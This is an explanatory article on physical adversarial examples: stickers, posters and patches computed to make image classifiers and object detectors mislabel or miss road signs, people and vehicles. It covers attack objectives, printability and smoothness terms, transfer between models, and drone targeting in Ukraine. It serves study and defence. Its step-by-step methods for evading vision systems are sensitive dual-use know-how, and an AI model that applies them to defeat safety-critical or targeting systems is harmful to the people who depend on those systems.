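# Stickers and patches that deceive machine vision, and what they mean for military systems

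## What a physical adversarial example is

In 2017 the American researchers Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and an image-recognition program labelled it "Speed Limit 45" (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*). They had computed the pattern to produce exactly that mistake, though the stickers looked like graffiti to a passer-by.

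A sign altered in this way is a physical adversarial example, meaning a real object that someone has deliberately changed so that a machine-vision model produces the wrong result from a camera image of it. Road signs became the usual subject partly because anyone can walk up to one, while an attacker may have no way into a car's computer. Armies are in a similar position, since they control the paint on their own trucks but not the software in an enemy drone. Whether a trick that works on a sign also works on a truck depends on details of how the software works.

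### From pixels to scores

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers, usually between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. A neural network processes these numbers in many layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored numbers (the weights), adds up the products, applies a simple step such as replacing negative results with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger shapes. The last layer gives one score for each label the network can assign, and a final step usually rescales the scores so that they add up to 1.

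The weights come from training. A program runs the network on thousands of labelled images and adjusts the weights a little each time, so that the right label scores higher. Since every step is arithmetic, anyone who has the weights can also calculate how a small change to any pixel would change any score, and attackers exploit this.

The model in the stop-sign study chose among 17 common American signs. With one set of stickers on the stop sign and the camera five feet away at an angle of 15 degrees, it gave "Speed Limit 45" a score of 0.39 and "Stop" a score of 0.30. The model outputs the label with the highest score, so it misclassified the sign even though the margin was narrow.

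### Classifiers and detectors

That model was a classifier, which gives one label to a whole image. Somebody has to isolate the object first, and in the main 2017 tests the researchers did this by cropping each picture to the sign by hand. A detector finds the objects in a whole scene, draws a box around each and labels them. Cars and drones generally need a detector because they have to find objects without a person cropping each picture.

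*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes attacks on YOLO v2, a widely used detector. YOLO v2 divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and considers five candidate boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all. For every box, the network outputs a confidence that the box contains an object, four numbers for its position and size, and a probability for each of 80 labels. The software multiplies the confidence by the highest label probability and discards the box if the product falls below a threshold, which was 0.1 in those experiments. It then removes boxes that largely overlap.

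Suppose a box has a confidence of 0.6 and a stop-sign probability of 0.5. The product is 0.30, and the detector keeps the box. If a pattern on the sign lowers the confidence to 0.15, the product falls to 0.075 and the detector discards the box, even though "stop sign" is still the most likely label. But to hide the sign, the attacker has to keep the product low for every box that might detect it, and those boxes change as the car approaches.

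This difference caused an early dispute. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the stickered signs did not mislead two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and argued that the classifier was a much easier target because its images had been cropped and resized. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) said that an attack on a road-sign classifier posed no particular threat, but that an attack on a detector would be "an entirely different matter". Researchers later did mislead detectors, but the famous stop sign experiment by itself only shows that a classifier can be misled when it is given cropped photographs.

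### The vocabulary of attacks

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes adversarial examples as inputs that stay similar to the original but change the model's output to suit the attacker. Physical examples fit this description less closely, because a camera may not register a very faint change. The pattern has to be visible, and its makers count on people ignoring it. *ShapeShifter* (2018), an attack on a stop-sign detector, describes its patterns as overt. When a printed or painted pattern covers only a limited area, researchers call it a patch. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) also lists laser patterns and textures projected onto traffic signs as physical attacks, alongside stickers and printed clothing.

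Attacks can be untargeted or targeted. Let f(x) be the label a model gives to image x, y the correct label and x′ the altered image. An untargeted attack succeeds whenever f(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only if f(x′) = y*, where y* is a wrong label chosen in advance. If a model labels a stickered stop sign "Yield", an untargeted attack has succeeded, but a targeted attack aimed at "Speed Limit 45" has failed. Targeted attacks are harder but can do more specific damage. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) gives the example of a car that speeds up at a stop sign, whereas untargeted attacks mostly disrupt the service.

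Attacks on detectors can also change whether an object is reported at all. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, distinguish hiding attacks, in which the detector fails to report a stop sign that is present, from appearing attacks, in which the attacker's pattern makes it report a stop sign that isn't there. An army would mostly want hiding attacks, to conceal its trucks. Appearing attacks could in principle draw fire onto an empty field.

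The attacker's knowledge of the model matters at least as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, as the 2017 researchers had of classifiers they built themselves. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's inner workings, though some can still submit images and see its outputs. A car's owner can do this by driving it past altered signs, but someone painting a truck to deceive an enemy drone rarely can.

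An attacker who cannot inspect the target model can compute the pattern on a surrogate, a model that the attacker can inspect. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) computed patterns on publicly available sign-recognition models and then tried them on production cars. A pattern that also works on the target is said to transfer. Transfer happens because models trained for the same task tend to divide up images in partly similar ways, but the pattern usually works less well on the target than on the surrogate. Outdoors, a stop-sign poster that Eykholt and colleagues had computed on YOLO v2 misled that detector in 72.5% of video frames and Faster R-CNN in 40.2%.

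*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, offers mixed evidence on how good a surrogate an army could get. Ukrainian developers build on open-source vision models, which an opponent can also download. But they encrypt the onboard software and retrain it often, so an opponent's copy may resemble the fielded model less and less.

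Percentages like those above are attack success rates. The 2017 study defined the rate for a targeted attack as follows:

success rate = (images where the clean sign gets the right label and the altered sign gets the attacker's label) ÷ (images where the clean sign gets the right label)

Each altered image has a clean counterpart taken from the same distance and angle. If the model labels the clean sign correctly from 18 of 20 camera positions, and gives the altered sign the attacker's label from 9 of those 18, the attack's success rate is 50%. The two positions where the model mislabeled the clean sign are excluded. Other studies count video frames or whole trials. The unit matters because a detector facing a hiding attack that works in 72.5% of frames still reports the sign in more than a quarter of them, which may be enough for a car to stop.

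### Computed patterns, odd paint, camouflage and decoys

A vision system can be wrong about a vehicle because of a computed pattern or for reasons unrelated to adversarial examples, and the two cases are easy to confuse.

To make a computed adversarial pattern, a designer runs a model and searches for the colours and shapes that push its scores the wrong way. The effect depends on their exact arrangement, so shuffling the pieces should remove most of it. This is why careful experimenters also test a random pattern of the same size.

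Paint can cause errors without any such computation, because the training data contained nothing like it. Engineers call such inputs out of distribution. *ShapeShifter* shows ordinary photographs of stop signs with graffiti or stickers, in another language, or partly covered by the elements. The detector mistook these signs for something else, though hardly any person would. An observer cannot tell by eye whether markings were computed to cause errors. The 2017 study prints a photograph of real graffiti on a stop sign next to its own computed stickers, which the researchers designed to look like graffiti. It is also unclear whether the stripes on trucks reported from the war in Ukraine were computed.

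Ordinary camouflage, such as netting or matching paint, hides an object from both people and software by breaking up its outline. Computed patches are designed to deceive software, and *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) notes that they often have high contrast and stand out to human observers. The distinction can be less clear when researchers compute patterns for a vehicle's whole surface, because they now also try to make these patterns suit the surroundings.

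A decoy is a separate object built to look like a target, such as an inflatable tank. A detector that labels it "tank" has done what its developers trained it to do, and a person watching the same video might agree. An appearing attack is different because its pattern need not look like a tank to anybody. CSIS reports that both sides in Ukraine use decoys and camouflage that confuse algorithms and operators, but also that AI software helps to spot decoys that fool the human eye. Both may be true, depending on the decoy and on how recent the training images are.

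The remedies differ too. Developers can photograph unfamiliar paint and add it to the training set. They can do the same with a computed pattern, but an attacker with a good enough surrogate model can compute another one. A thermal camera may be more useful than retraining against an inflatable tank, since it can detect whether a vehicle has an engine that ran recently.

### Where a weapon uses machine vision

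A drone's software may use the camera at several points in an attack, and a misleading pattern would not matter equally at each. (Some drones also navigate by matching the ground below to stored maps, a separate task in which the paint on a truck should play little part.)

First, a detector searches the video for anything that resembles a vehicle or a person. A hiding attack would have most of its effect at this stage, but detectors miss many targets even without an attack. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, one of its systems finds 70% of the enemy equipment shown in its video streams. Any claim that a pattern hides vehicles has to be measured against that ordinary miss rate.

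Next, the software may propose targets to a person. *Napadalni droni z umetno inteligenco so tu*, in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, describes drone footage with coloured frames round people and vehicles, sometimes with a label and an "engage" option. If the detector misses a truck, the lack of a frame could steer the operator's attention elsewhere, but the operator can still spot the truck in the footage.

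Once somebody has chosen a target, the software follows it. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes drones that store an image of the target and stay locked on while it moves. This kind of tracker searches each frame for whatever resembles the area marked in the previous one, and it doesn't need to label the object. A pattern that lowers a detector's "truck" score might therefore do little at this stage, and a bold pattern might even make the truck easier to follow. Designs vary, though, and one Ukrainian module that CSIS saw also runs a neural network that keeps redrawing the target's outline. A pattern could conceivably disrupt that process.

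In the last seconds of flight, the software steers the drone into the target, often with no link to the operator, usually because of jamming. On the Hornet, a mid-range strike drone, steep dives can also break the satellite connection, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. Without the link, nobody can correct an error, but a person has normally chosen the target by then.

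A weapon that does all of this without a person choosing the target is an autonomous weapon. The US Defense Department's definition, which CSIS quotes, covers systems that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Most of the systems Ukraine fields don't meet that definition. ArmyInform's *Smart Weapons* (2026) reports that over 70 AI and machine-vision systems were in use there in August 2026, and the ministry says that a human operator makes the final decision on targets. However, Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports on a Swedish drone that chose and bombed a target itself, using a map that people had drawn. When nobody confirms the target, a detector's mistake during the search can lead directly to a strike.

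### What different kinds of evidence can show

In a controlled experiment, researchers film the same object with and without the pattern, so they can establish that the pattern caused the error. They mostly use models they chose and could inspect. *AdvScene* (2026) describes the evaluation of physical attacks as still limited. Tests on commercial cars and cameras show whether a pattern transfers to a closed product, but when it fails, the testers often have to guess why. Experiments with drones and overhead images add the effects of height, motion blur and targets only a few pixels wide. Tests of defences show how much of an attack's effect remains once the other side responds.

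Reports from a war can show what soldiers paint on their vehicles, and sometimes which vehicles drones hit. They seldom compare painted and unpainted vehicles under the same conditions, so they can rarely show that the paint affected whether a vehicle was hit. Experts have to infer from these findings how weapons with secret software would behave. Legal analysis can establish who would be responsible for a strike on the wrong target, but experiments are needed to show whether a pattern could cause one.

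## How a pattern is computed to survive printing, distance and angle

Researchers first computed adversarial patterns for image files, where they could adjust every pixel, and found that changes too faint for a person to notice often made a model mislabel the image. Patterns for real objects need a longer calculation, because the printer, the viewpoint and the camera all alter the pattern before it reaches the model. Both kinds exploit the same weakness in the model, and researchers still disagree about its cause.

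### Why small changes mislead a model

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like a simple weighted sum. An early guess had been nearly the opposite, that the networks are too complicated and nonlinear and fit their training data too closely.

A toy model shows the idea. It takes 1,000 inputs, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and reports a truck if the total is above zero. Some weights are positive and some negative, and their average size is 0.1. An attacker who knows the weights moves every input by 0.02, up or down, whichever lowers the total. The score then falls by

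0.02 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 2

A truck that scored 1.5 now scores −0.5, and the model misses it. Yet each input changed by only 0.02, or about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.06. In general, the deliberate changes shift the score by ε × m × n, where ε is the change to each input, m the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs. Real photographs have far more than 1,000 inputs, so tiny changes can add up to a large shift in the score.

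An attacker with a sticker cannot adjust every input, since the camera also films the road and the sky, and it might not pick up a change of 0.02. But a sticker can turn black to white. If it changes 50 inputs, or 5% of the image, by 1.0 each, the score shifts by 50 × 0.1 × 1.0 = 5. Each unit of change still moves the score by 0.1, as it did with the faint change, but the sticker makes 50 units of change instead of 20 because it doesn't have to be invisible. An attacker who finds the area with the largest weights can shift the score further.

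Real networks aren't single weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that engineers build them largely from parts that behave in a nearly linear way, because such networks are easier to train. They tested the idea with a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

change to the image = ε × sign(∇J)

Here J measures how wrong the model's output is, and its gradient, ∇J, gives how quickly J changes with each input. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so every input moves by ε in the direction that increases the error. On handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, the error rate was 99.9% for a simple classifier and 89.4% for a deeper network, though people could still read the digits.

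The success of such a crude shortcut is decent evidence for the linear account, but a stricter test went against it. Many networks are linear in pieces. Within one region of possible images, the network is an exact weighted sum, and at the region's border the weights change. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) checked whether real images and their adversarial versions lie in the same region, as the strict linear account assumes. They did not, and the network was less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. A looser version of the account could still be true, since the score can fall steadily even as the image crosses many borders. But it doesn't explain why training produces weights that make the network vulnerable to faint changes.

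*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to features in the training images, where a feature is any measurable property of an image. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after the worst change the attacker is allowed to make. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y × f(x) for an image x is above zero, and non-robust if small changes to the images can push that average below zero. A cat's ears are probably a robust feature, while a faint texture common in photographs of cats may be useful but non-robust. Training optimizes only for accuracy, so the network learns to use both kinds.

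The researchers' main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training image faintly so that an existing model gave it a wrong label, then recorded that label as correct. To a person, the whole set looked mislabelled. When they chose the wrong labels at random, a new model trained on this set still labelled 63.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original set. In a harder version, they gave all images in a class the same wrong label, so that the visible shapes consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The model still reached 43.7%, so it must have learned something real about the classes from the faint changes.

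This doesn't hold for all adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) computed changes designed to mislead one network but not ten others trained for the same task. These changes misled the target network in 98.6% of cases and a newly trained network in 0.8%. Changes computed in the usual way misled the new network in 52.1%. A model trained on images altered in Nakkiran's way, with their wrong labels, learned almost nothing useful about ordinary photographs. So some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this in their reply, and said they had never meant to say that non-robust features were the only cause.

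In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned how much the faint, non-robust features have to do with the objects in an image. They trained networks in four ways, three of which used no labels, on images that contained only robust or only non-robust features. On CIFAR-10, the robust features kept at least 79% of the usefulness of the full images under every method, while the non-robust features kept as little as 31%. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are more like shortcuts for one style of training than properties of the objects themselves.

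More recent explanations concern how networks represent features internally. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, start from the fact that networks often represent more features than they have numbers to store them in. ResNet-18, a common classifier, uses 512 numbers to choose among 1,000 labels. The features have to overlap, which researchers call superposition, so activating one also activates others slightly. Ordinary images activate few features at once, so the overlap does little harm, but an attacker can slightly activate many features in a combination that natural images never produce. In small artificial networks with enough room to keep the features separate, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. In image classifiers, a change that turned "truck" into "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and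 raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) think overlap might even be the main cause, though they could vary it directly only in toy models and had to infer it in a real classifier. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) connects overlap to non-robust features. A toy network with 100 features, trained on adversarial examples, dropped exactly the 70 designed to be non-robust. But Elimadi had made those 70 thirty times fainter than the others, which probably explains much of the result.

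None of these explanations has displaced the others. Stevinson and colleagues write that researchers now expect several causes, and they present overlap as a sufficient cause of adversarial examples but not the only one. The older explanations seem partial but compatible. Near-linearity explains how small changes add up, and non-robust features help explain which changes work. However, nearly all of this evidence comes from faint changes spread across whole image files. A sticker is conspicuous and confined to one area, so the explanations may apply to it only in part.

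### The 2017 objective, term by term

Eykholt and colleagues called their method for the stop sign Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. It begins with a problem about a single image x: find the smallest change δ that makes the model f give the label y\*, which in their case was "Speed Limit 45". Computers handle this more easily as one quantity to minimise:

λ‖δ‖ + J(f(x + δ), y\*)

The first term measures the size of the change, and the second measures how far the model's output is from the attacker's label. A pattern that minimises this sum may work in one photograph and fail in the next. Eykholt and colleagues therefore extended it to

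λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over views of J(f(x + T(M·δ)), y\*)

**The loss J** is the term that makes the pattern deceive the model. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the score for the attacker's label, y\*. If "Speed Limit 45" is that label and has a score of 0.10, J is 2.30. At a score of 0.80, J is 0.22. The scores add up to 1, so raising the score for "Speed Limit 45" leaves less for the other labels, including "Stop". For an untargeted attack, the designer drops y\* and pushes the output away from the correct label instead.

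The pattern δ is a grid of colour changes, one for each pixel of the image. The search adjusts only these changes and keeps the network's weights fixed, whereas ordinary training adjusts the weights.

**The mask M** is a grid of the same size, with ones where the attacker may put a sticker and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying M by δ point by point removes every change outside the stickers. This keeps the pattern off the background, which the attacker does not control, and lets the attacker choose an inconspicuous shape, such as graffiti.

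Eykholt and colleagues also found that the position of the mask matters, and chose it in two rounds. In the first, the mask covered the whole sign and the size term was the L1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all the changes. Using this norm favours a few strong changes over many weak ones. For example, the L1 norm is 1 if one point changes by 1.0, but 10 if 100 points each change by 0.1. The search therefore concentrated the pattern on the areas where it had most effect, and the researchers put the stickers there. In the second round, they recomputed the colours with the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, which is 1 in both examples.

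The weight λ sets how heavily the optimization penalizes visible changes. A high λ makes the pattern fainter but reduces its effect on the scores. On a Right Turn sign, the researchers confined the changes to the arrow and raised λ to keep them subtle.

**The alignment T** fits the pattern to each photograph. If the sign is tilted or far away, T tilts or shrinks the pattern to match before adding it. Without T, the program would test the stickers at the same size and angle in every photograph, regardless of how the sign appeared.

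**The non-printability score (NPS)** penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Sharif and colleagues introduced it for printed spectacle frames that misled face recognition. For each colour in the pattern, the program measures the distance to every colour on a list of printable ones and multiplies these distances together. It then adds up the products. If a colour is on the list, one distance is zero and so is the whole product. Suppose a printer can produce only three greys, with values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A pattern grey of 0.5 scores zero, and a grey of 0.7 scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024. A printer may still print a listed colour slightly wrong, and the score does not account for this error.

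The program starts with a pattern, adds it to a batch of photographs, runs the network and calculates how each point of the pattern affects the total. It adjusts the pattern slightly and repeats these steps many times. Then somebody prints the result, cuts out the stickers and puts them on the sign.

### Averaging over many views

The average in the last term is the main reason the pattern still works outdoors. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed the same idea at about the same time and named it expectation over transformation. A transformation is anything that happens to the pattern on its way to the model, such as rotation, shrinking, dimmer light or camera noise. "Expectation" is the statistical term for an average of all possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is.

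The table shows why an attacker would care about the average, using invented scores for the attacker's label for two patterns, each at three distances.

| Pattern | 5 metres | 15 metres | 30 metres | Average score | Average loss J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to close range | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 1.17 |
| Tuned to all distances | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

A designer who tested only at 5 metres would pick the close-range pattern. With that pattern, another label could easily outscore the attacker's by 15 metres, and one certainly does at 30 metres. The pattern tuned to all distances always scores below 0.99, but the attacker's label ranks first at every distance. The logarithm in J widens the gap between the two patterns, because one very poor view lowers J more than one nearly perfect view raises it.

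The program cannot test every possible view, so it draws a new sample at each step. Over many steps, it adjusts the pattern to work under a wide range of conditions, so that the effect does not depend on any one of them. For solid objects, Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 computer-generated views. Because generating views was slow, they reused up to 80% of each batch in the next step. They then had a toy turtle 3D-printed with a computed colouring, and a classifier labelled it "rifle" from most angles.

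Athalye and colleagues report that a pattern generally has to be stronger and more visible to survive a wider range of transformations. In their simulations, the classifier gave flat pictures that only had to survive changes such as rotation, rescaling and noise the attacker's label in 96.4% of views on average. For solid objects seen from all sides, the average was 83.4%, even though the colour changes were about a hundred times as large by the researchers' measure. The objects and settings differed too, so the comparison is only rough. Because it must survive more views, a pattern that has to work on a vehicle from every side and height is harder to compute than one for a sign that drivers see from the front.

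The designer also has to guess the range of views in which the pattern must work. Athalye and colleagues simulated all their views, along with errors in the printed colours, and found that the real objects still deceived the classifier. Eykholt and colleagues argued that simulation can miss subtle physical effects, so they combined real photographs of the sign, taken at various distances and angles, with simulated changes in brightness and position. Real photographs seem the safer choice where an attacker can get them. An army trying to deceive a drone's camera would have to guess the lens, the height and the angle of approach.

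Simulating more conditions doesn't always help. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that adding weather effects to the calculation did not reliably improve the patches and could make them worse. Strips placed around a car were the best layout in simulation, but after printing, a patch on the roof worked better.

### What changes for a detector

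The original J covered only a classifier's single list of scores, but a hiding attack has to suppress every box in which the detector might report the sign. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues therefore replaced J with the highest stop-sign probability in any box, and had the program lower that probability.

The program minimises the highest probability that any box assigns to the sign, because a low average can still leave one box above the detector's threshold. Suppose the detector reports anything above 0.1, and three boxes assign the sign probabilities of 0.24, 0.02 and 0.01. The average is only 0.09, but the detector still reports the sign because of the first box. Minimising the maximum makes the program lower whichever probability is currently highest. The researchers also added more variation in the sign's size, position and perspective, since a sign moves from one grid cell to another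 as a car approaches. For an appearing attack, the designer instead raises the probability in some box.

Since YOLO v2 multiplies a box's confidence by its best label probability, an attacker can lower either number. Researchers call that confidence the box's objectness. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, compared the options for a patch of about 40 by 40 centimetres that a person holds in front of the body. They pasted the patches into photographs of pedestrians and counted how many of the people YOLO v2 still found, relative to the same photographs without a patch:

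| Patch | People still found |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 87% |
| Lowers the "person" probability | 78% |
| Lowers the product of both numbers | 39% |
| Lowers objectness | 26% |

The noise patch shows that covering part of a person costs the detector some detections whatever the pattern. Lowering the "person" probability achieved only a little more than that. Patches computed in this way tended to turn into a different object, and one that lowered the product came to look like a teddy bear, which is among the labels YOLO v2 can assign. Lowering objectness avoids the problem because it counts against every label at once. (Some detectors have no separate objectness output, and an attacker would have to lower their label scores directly.)

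Thys and colleagues minimised a sum of three terms: the highest objectness in the image, a non-printability score and a smoothness penalty called total variation. Their version of the non-printability score uses only the distance to the nearest printable colour, so the grey of 0.7 in the earlier example would cost 0.2. Total variation measures how much neighbouring points differ. If p(i, j) is the brightness of the point in row i and column j, the penalty is

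TV = sum over all points of √[(p(i, j) − p(i+1, j))² + (p(i, j) − p(i, j+1))²]

In a grid of four by four points with the left half black and the right half white, only the border between the halves contributes, and the total is 4. A chessboard pattern has the same number of black and white points but a total of about 18.7, because every point differs from its neighbours. From far away, a camera blurs the chessboard into an even grey and its effect disappears, while the two halves stay visible from much farther away. Without the penalty, the search tends to produce noisy patterns much like the chessboard. Eykholt and colleagues also replaced the size term λ‖M·δ‖ with a smoothness term when they moved to detectors, so the pattern could be of any strength provided that it wasn't too finely detailed.

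Too much smoothing leaves the program little freedom to find an effective pattern. In 2026, Woo and Lee used almost the same three terms as Thys and colleagues had in 2019. Woo and Lee weighted printability at 0.01 and total variation at 2.5, choosing 2.5 because the patches looked fairly natural and still worked well. They did not vary the two weights together, so a better combination may exist.

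### Why patterns transfer, and why they often fail to

Everything so far assumes that the attacker has the target model's weights. Without them, the attacker computes the pattern on a surrogate model and hopes that it also fools the target.

A pattern computed on one model may also deceive another, and each explanation of adversarial examples gives a reason why. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, a change misleads a model because of its direction, and models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a direction that misleads one will often mislead another. They trained twelve networks on handwritten digits from different random starting points and combined their outputs. Examples computed on one of the networks gave the group an error rate of 87.9%, compared with 91.1% for examples computed on all twelve.

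Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to shared non-robust features. They trained five types of network on their apparently mislabelled photographs, which they had altered using a network called ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often misled the types that learned most from these photographs, as one would expect if those types pick up the same faint features as ResNet-50. Nakkiran's examples are consistent with this result, since they did not transfer and a new model learned nothing from them.

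Stevinson and colleagues controlled the cause directly in small artificial networks by varying how strongly the inputs in the training data were correlated, which determined how similarly different networks arranged their overlapping features. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their features differently and 5% of attacks transferred. The figure rose to 33% when inputs were correlated in pairs and 98% when a correlation pattern covered all inputs. Real detectors trained on similar photographs presumably fall somewhere in between, but an outsider can't tell where.

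The most basic reason transfer fails is that the objective has no term for other models. The program keeps any change that lowers the loss on the surrogate, whether the change exploits a feature many models share or a quirk peculiar to the surrogate. The more the pattern depends on such quirks, the less effective it is against the target.

Differences in training add to this. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples hardly transferred between networks trained in different ways, such as with and without labels. The objects a detector is trained to recognise can also matter. Thys and colleagues expected a patch resembling a teddy bear to work less well on a detector that had never learned to recognise teddy bears.

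The detector's design also affects whether a pattern works, but the effect is hard to predict. YOLO v2 finds and labels objects in a single pass, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then labels them. Thys and colleagues report that their person-hiding patches, computed on YOLO v2, did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN. The stop-sign poster from 2018 transferred between the same two detectors almost perfectly indoors, but lost nearly half its effect outdoors. A pattern that barely succeeds on the surrogate can easily fail when a new model and poor light both weaken its effect.

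Thys and colleagues suggest computing a pattern on several detectors at once. This extends expectation over transformation by averaging the loss over models as well as views, so the pattern depends less on the quirks of any one model. An attacker can also leave one public model out and test the finished pattern on it to estimate roughly how well it transfers. Both steps help only if the target resembles the public models, which an army can rarely check for an enemy drone.

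## Controlled experiments on road signs and everyday objects

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers showed that patterns computed to deceive vision models can still work after being printed and photographed, first on sheets of paper and then on road signs, toys and people. The models they attacked are now old, but people still cite these experiments as proof that stickers can deceive cars or weapons, so it matters what each experiment measured.

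### Printed photographs and spectacle frames

In earlier attacks on neural networks, researchers had fed altered image files straight into the model. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether altered images would still fool a model after being printed and photographed. They altered photographs with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel in a single step, and with slower methods that take many small steps. They printed the results on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the cropped pictures to Inception v3, a publicly available classifier. They did not adapt the alterations for printing.

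When the one-step method had changed each pixel by up to 16 of the 255 brightness steps, Inception v3 labelled 36.4% of the photographed prints correctly. Its accuracy was 79.8% on unaltered images printed and photographed with the same equipment, so the pattern caused most of the errors. A slower method, aimed at whichever label had the lowest score, was much stronger on image files, where accuracy fell to 1.0%, but lost most of its effect on paper. Accuracy on photographs of those prints was 60.0%, compared with 71.1% for unaltered prints. Kurakin and colleagues think that many small steps produce finer changes, which a printer and camera destroy more easily. As a demonstration, they also held some prints up to a phone app that ran a different model. The app mislabelled them too, but they did not measure how often.

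*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes the same kind of test with six images and a newer phone. Printing removed the effect of both the one-step and the many-step changes, and the classifier labelled the pictures correctly. When the researchers included the effects of the printer and camera in the calculation, the changes survived, and in many cases the classifier got nothing right. Kurakin and colleagues had expected that an attacker who allowed for the camera would do better. Six images are too few to settle why the one-step method worked in 2016 and failed here.

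In *Accessorize to a crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) printed patterned spectacle frames that let the wearer either avoid recognition by a face-recognition program or pass for someone else. Most of their attacks were white-box. Kurakin and colleagues had changed every pixel slightly, whereas Sharif and colleagues could change only the pixels on the frames, but by a large amount. Stickers and patches also make large changes to a limited area. The test conditions were easy, with little variation in distance, pose or lighting. A camera on a car, by contrast, sees a road sign first as a few pixels and then, seconds later, from close by and at an angle.

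### The 2017 stop-sign study

Eykholt and colleagues wanted a pattern that would work throughout that approach. They trained two classifiers themselves. LISA-CNN, trained on the 17 most common types of sign in a collection of American road-sign images, labelled 91% of its test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN, trained on a German collection, labelled 95.7% correctly. The researchers had no German stop sign to experiment on, so they replaced the German stop signs in that collection with American ones.

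The researchers computed the patterns with RP2 and produced them in three forms. A poster covered the whole stop sign and looked like a faded version of it. One set of stickers imitated graffiti with the words "love" and "hate", and a second, in black and white, imitated abstract art. The patterns were designed to make the American classifier label the stop sign "Speed Limit 45" and the German one label it "Speed Limit 80".

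In the stationary test, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. Five of these were at 5 feet, at angles of up to 60 degrees. Beyond 20 feet, they photographed the sign only head-on. For the drive-by test, they mounted a phone on a car and filmed from about 250 feet away until the car passed the sign, on a straight track at up to 20 mph. They used every tenth frame, because a car's computer would probably not classify every frame.

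| Pattern on the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary images | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Art-like stickers | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Graffiti-like stickers | American signs | 66.67% | no figure |
| Art-like stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

All of these are targeted success rates. Each stationary figure rests on 15 images, so a single image is worth almost seven percentage points.

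The graffiti-like stickers failed in five positions, four at 5 feet and one at 10 feet. In four of the five, the classifier still labelled the sign "Stop". The stickers worked every time from 15 feet and beyond. The failures at close range would matter little to an attacker, since a car that recognises a stop sign only from 5 feet away has no room left to brake. Eykholt and colleagues suspected that a mismatch in the regions the stickers covered had weakened them.

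The American classifier gave the attacker's label more often than the German one (100% against 80% in the table), but with less confidence and sometimes by a narrow margin. The art-like stickers never raised its score for "Speed Limit 45" above 0.79, whereas the German classifier usually scored "Speed Limit 80" above 0.85 when the attack succeeded.

Both classifiers were reliable on clean stop signs. The American one labelled the clean sign correctly from every position and in every drive-by frame, so distance and light are unlikely to explain its errors on the stickered sign. However, the experiments did not include a comparison with random stickers of the same size, so some of the wrong labels might have appeared with any stickers. Random stickers are less likely to have produced the same preselected label from all 15 positions.

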